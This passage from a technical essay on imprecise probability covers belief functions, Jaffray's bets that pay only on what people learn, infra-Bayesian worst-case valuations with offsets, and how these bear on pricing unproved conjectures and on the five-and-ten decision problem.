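| 2 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

A belief function would have to give the last event at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. Walley (1999) argues in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* that belief functions can't represent some common types of uncertainty, and that sets of distributions are considerably more general.

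To get belief functions, Kerkvliet and Meester need a further condition, which concerns what each bet is guaranteed to pay, given what the agent fully believes. They add up these guarantees for the bets in a collection. If one collection's total is at least as high as another's, whatever the agent might fully believe, its total buying price must be at least as high too. Shares in φ and ¬φ bought together as a single bet guarantee 1, but someone with no evidence is guaranteed nothing from either share alone. She can therefore price each share at 0 and still pay 1 for the pair.

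They consider this condition very reasonable, but concede that any requirement beyond avoiding guaranteed losses is debatable. In the example with four outcomes, the agent breaks the condition without being open to a Dutch book.

### Bets that pay only on what people learn

In 1989, the economist Jean-Yves Jaffray derived belief functions while keeping a single price. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2015), in *Coherence in the aggregate*, describe his game as follows:

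1. A bookmaker posts one price for each sentence.
2. A gambler buys or sells any number of shares at those prices.
3. Both learn that some sentence e is true. It isn't a contradiction, but it may leave other questions open.
4. A share in φ pays 1 if e entails φ by truth tables, and 0 otherwise.

Jaffray proved that the bookmaker is safe from a sure loss exactly when those prices are the values of some belief function. This is another case of the hull theorem. The payoff vectors for φ and ¬φ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the last applies if e leaves φ open. Their average with weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 is (0.3, 0.2), which matches the buying prices above.

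Petturiti and Vantaggi (2021) explain in *How to assess coherent beliefs* that Jaffray had in mind contracts that take effect before anyone knows the whole truth. Suppose the football student hears on the radio only that the home team did not lose. His share in "the home team does not lose" pays 1, while his shares in "home win" and "draw" pay nothing. If he gives this report a weight of 0.1, his 0.80 makes sense. Petturiti and Vantaggi show that the prices must be ordinary probabilities if people always learn the whole truth. They also show that measuring accuracy by squared distance leads to the same belief functions as betting.

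Jaffray's rule pays the worst case for the buyer, which is the best case for the seller. A share in φ under this rule is an ordinary share in "people will learn that φ". Its price can be low because φ is probably false, or because nobody is likely to find out whether φ is true.

### Are unproved and refuted sentences partly resolved?

Jaffray's rule works quite well for a conjecture with a deadline. By the deadline, mathematicians may have proved the twin prime conjecture, refuted it or done neither. If they have done neither, shares in the conjecture and in its negation both pay nothing. The number theorist's 0.9 and 0.2 aren't safe prices for these shares, because at most one share pays. But they are safe as selling prices for ordinary shares, with weights of 0.8 on the conjecture, 0.1 on its negation and 0.1 on "undecided".

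The restriction to truth tables in step 4 matters a lot. The axioms of arithmetic entail every theorem, including the ones nobody has proved, so if learning the axioms counted as learning everything they entail, only sentences the axioms can't settle would remain open. With truth tables alone, Jaffray's rule closely resembles the theorem prover in logical induction. A share pays on a given day if the sentence is true in every world still plausible.

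A bet on "the conjecture or its negation" also pays immediately under this rule, whichever is true. Negri instead analyzes bets on uncertain sentences using a logic in which a sentence can be true, false or neutral. If φ is neutral, so are ¬φ and φ ∨ ¬φ. That may fit an event that neither happened nor failed to happen, but most mathematicians think the twin prime conjecture is either true or false, so Jaffray's rule seems better here.

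Still, some mathematicians would object to pricing a conjecture by the chance of a proof. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. If bets pay only on its theorems, someone who is sure that it is consistent should pay nothing for a share in the sentence that states this. Her price reflects what she expects the prover to find, which may be very different from what she thinks is true.

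A refuted sentence is fully resolved. Once the program has refuted "the program takes the 10", a share in that sentence pays 0 and a share in its negation pays 1, so the sentence's buying and selling prices are both 0.

The program's values under the supposition that it takes the 10 are harder to handle. Adding that supposition to everything the program has learned produces a contradiction, so shares in "it gets 10 dollars" and "it gets nothing" would both pay in full. Jaffray avoids this by requiring that e not be a contradiction, and Petturiti and Vantaggi likewise exclude the impossible event.

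One could instead say that the refutation leaves everything about the 10 undecided. The program would then buy a share in "it gets 10 dollars" only at 0 and sell one only at 1. These prices are safe but uninformative about the bill. To narrow the gap, the program would have to keep some of what it knows under the supposition and set aside the rest, and Jaffray's rule provides no way to choose what to keep.

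### Infra-Bayesianism

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a more elaborate theory of worst-case prices by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) starts from a problem with Bayesian learning. An agent that is part of the world can't hold a hypothesis that describes the whole world exactly, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents more complex than it. But it might learn a single property of the world, such as that every other bit in a sequence is 0. Its hypothesis is then the set of all distributions with that property. It chooses the policy that does best if an adversary called Murphy picks the worst distribution in the set.

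Sets of distributions aren't enough for this, because an agent that updates each distribution separately may abandon a good plan. Kosoy and Appel give an example with a fair coin. An agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails" and receives a reward. There are two possible environments:

- In COPY, it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

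The best plan is to always say "tails", which has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only the rewards still available, either answer could give it 1 or 0, so it has no reason to follow its plan.

To correct this, the agent also records the expected reward from the branch where the coin lands tails. This *offset* is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The branch it is in has probability 0.5, so its values are:

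| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent now says "tails", as it had planned. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are therefore sets of pairs (m, b). Here m assigns weights that need not sum to 1, and b is an offset. For present purposes, neither is ever negative. The value of a payoff f between 0 and 1 is

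$$E(f) = \min_{(m,b)} \big[\, m(f) + b \,\big],$$

where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs multiplied by their weights. (If the set is infinite, one may need a limit instead of a minimum.)

If every m is a probability distribution and every offset is 0, these values are superadditive. The distribution that is worst for f may not be worst for g, so the worst case for f + g is at least as good as the two separate worst cases added together. With nonzero offsets, superadditivity can fail, but the value of an average of two payoffs is still at least the average of their values.

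Kosoy and Appel claim fairly little about logic in the introduction. They say that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to a form of updateless decision theory, describe applications to embedded agency and reflection as more speculative, and leave the logic of these hypotheses for later posts. The closest they come to an impossible supposition is the Nirvana trick. Each environment has one of the agent's possible policies written into it as a prediction. If the agent departs from that policy, it receives an extremely good reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he picks an environment whose prediction is correct.

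In the five-and-ten problem, one environment would predict that the program takes the 5 and another that it takes the 10. If the program considers taking the 10, its outcome is Nirvana in the first environment and 10 dollars in the second. The worst case is 10 dollars, so it takes the 10. The contradiction does no harm because it counts as the best possible outcome, and the program chooses by the worst one. But this works only because somebody has already specified that the program gets 10 dollars in the environment that predicts the 10. A program that has only its own source code still has to work that out.

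In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski complains that infra-Bayesianism doesn't "respect logic" and that it isn't clear how to make it do so. He means that it doesn't require the agent to assign probability 1 to what it has proved and 0 to what it has refuted. He doesn't claim that infra-Bayesian agents will therefore do badly, and thinks they might cross the troll's bridge without showing us what the correct reasoning is. A reply from the infra-Bayesian side suggests studying the bridge with an infra-Bayesian modal logic, but doesn't predict what would happen. Demski also thought that one might combine the approach with logical induction by letting the market's buying and selling prices differ, though he didn't know how to formalise this.

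More recent work mainly concerns learning. Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction. It presents the theory as a framework for studying artificial learning and intelligence. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the theory to plan for the worst case, and identifies the offset as what distinguishes it from directly applying sets of distributions.

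### Upper probabilities and proof lengths

Appel's proof-length valuations are subadditive, like upper probabilities, which represent selling prices. But they also satisfy the excluded-middle condition, so they can be interpreted as upper probabilities only if they are additive.

Take any set of probability distributions, and let $\overline{P}(\varphi)$ be the highest probability that any of them gives φ (or the limit of these probabilities, if none is highest). Let $\underline{P}(\varphi)$ be the lowest. A distribution that gives φ the lowest probability gives ¬φ the highest, so $\overline{P}(\neg\varphi) = 1 - \underline{P}(\varphi)$, an identity that *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* also gives. Therefore

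$$\overline{P}(\varphi) + \overline{P}(\neg\varphi) = 1 + \big[\,\overline{P}(\varphi) - \underline{P}(\varphi)\,\big].$$

If the left side is 1, the bracket is 0, so every distribution in the set gives φ the same probability. If this holds for every φ, the set contains just one distribution, and the upper probabilities are that distribution's probabilities, which are additive.

The valuation that gives 1/2 to each of three payoffs and to each pair of them satisfies the excluded-middle condition but isn't additive, so it can't give the upper probabilities of any set of distributions. The same is true of Appel's example with four outcomes.

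Appel's values can also fail as selling prices in practice. In the table of refutation lengths for the bills, "old or new" was worth 0.40, while "old or nothing" and "new or nothing" were worth 0.70 each. A program that sells one share in each at these prices receives 1.80. Under ordinary settlement, exactly two of the three shares pay, so the program loses 0.20. The program's original three numbers were safe as selling prices because "new or nothing" did not have to sell for only 0.70. With the weights given earlier, it sells for 0.90.

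Infra-Bayesian offsets change the answer. The following construction isn't in Kosoy and Appel's posts, but it follows from their formula. Let V be any valuation on finitely many outcomes that gives 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain one, and never more to an event than to anything it entails. For each event C, include one pair in the set:

- Its offset is V(C).
- Its weight on each outcome outside C is 1 − V(C), and its weight on each outcome inside C is 0.

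The minimum value that the pairs give a share in an event D is V(D). The pair for D values the share at exactly V(D), and no other pair values it lower. If D entails C, the pair for C values the share at V(C), which is at least V(D). Otherwise some outcome in D lies outside C, so the pair for C values the share at V(C) + (1 − V(C)) = 1 or more.

Appel's conditions imply everything this construction needs, so infra-Bayesian hypotheses can reproduce any proof-length valuation on finitely many outcomes. This is a limited success, because the construction works equally well for almost any numbers. Elliott's complaint about unrestricted impossible worlds, that the model is a complicated way of listing the values, could apply here too. The offsets were also supposed to record rewards from other branches, and it isn't clear what they would record here.

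### What price gaps cost

The usual objection to price gaps is that they leave people unable to decide. Someone who buys φ at 0.30 and sells it at 0.80 won't trade at 0.50. A trader can wait for a better offer, but the program has to take one of the two bills.

Suppose its weights for the 10 are 0.3 on getting 10 dollars, 0.2 on getting nothing and 0.5 on "undecided". The expected payoff of taking the 10 is then between 3 and 8 dollars, compared with 5 dollars for the other bill. A pessimist takes the 5 because it compares the lowest expectations, while an optimist compares the highest and takes the 10. A program that insists on a bill being better under every distribution can't choose. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several such rules, using a set of distributions that give heads a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. An agent whose buying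 and selling prices differ can therefore still choose, but it needs a rule for choosing as well as its prices.

A gap between buying and selling prices can also make people miss sure gains. Suppose someone offers the woman with the 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 weights a share in φ for 0.50, and later a share in ¬φ for 0.45. Both offers are above her buying prices, so she refuses them, although the two shares together would have cost 0.95 and paid 1. Someone with additive prices would have accepted at least one offer, because their prices for the two shares would sum to 1.

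If both offers come at once, the woman accepts them, since she values the pair at 1. She misses the gain only if she considers each offer alone without expecting the other. Missing it is a drawback, but she loses nothing she already had, so a bookie can't take money from her this way.

Pessimism has a further cost that planning doesn't remove. Suppose someone puts weight 1/3 on drawing a red ball and 2/3 on "black or yellow, undecided". Here are the buying prices for four bets:

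| Bet | Buying price | With yellow added | Buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

She prefers red to black, but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Adding yellow improves both bets in exactly the same cases, so it seemingly shouldn't reverse her preference. Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this reversal. Jaffray and Wakker (1993) examine a weaker principle that covers only unambiguous events, and yellow isn't one of them. Whether her preferences are reasonable depends on whether one thinks people should care about not knowing the odds.

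For an ordinary question, evidence can narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. The woman could draw some balls and see how many are black. The program could have narrowed its gap by exploring, but not after proving that it takes the 5. If it starts with no information about the 10, the worst case for taking the 10 remains 0 dollars, so a pessimistic program takes the 5 for much the same reason as the program with the spurious proof.
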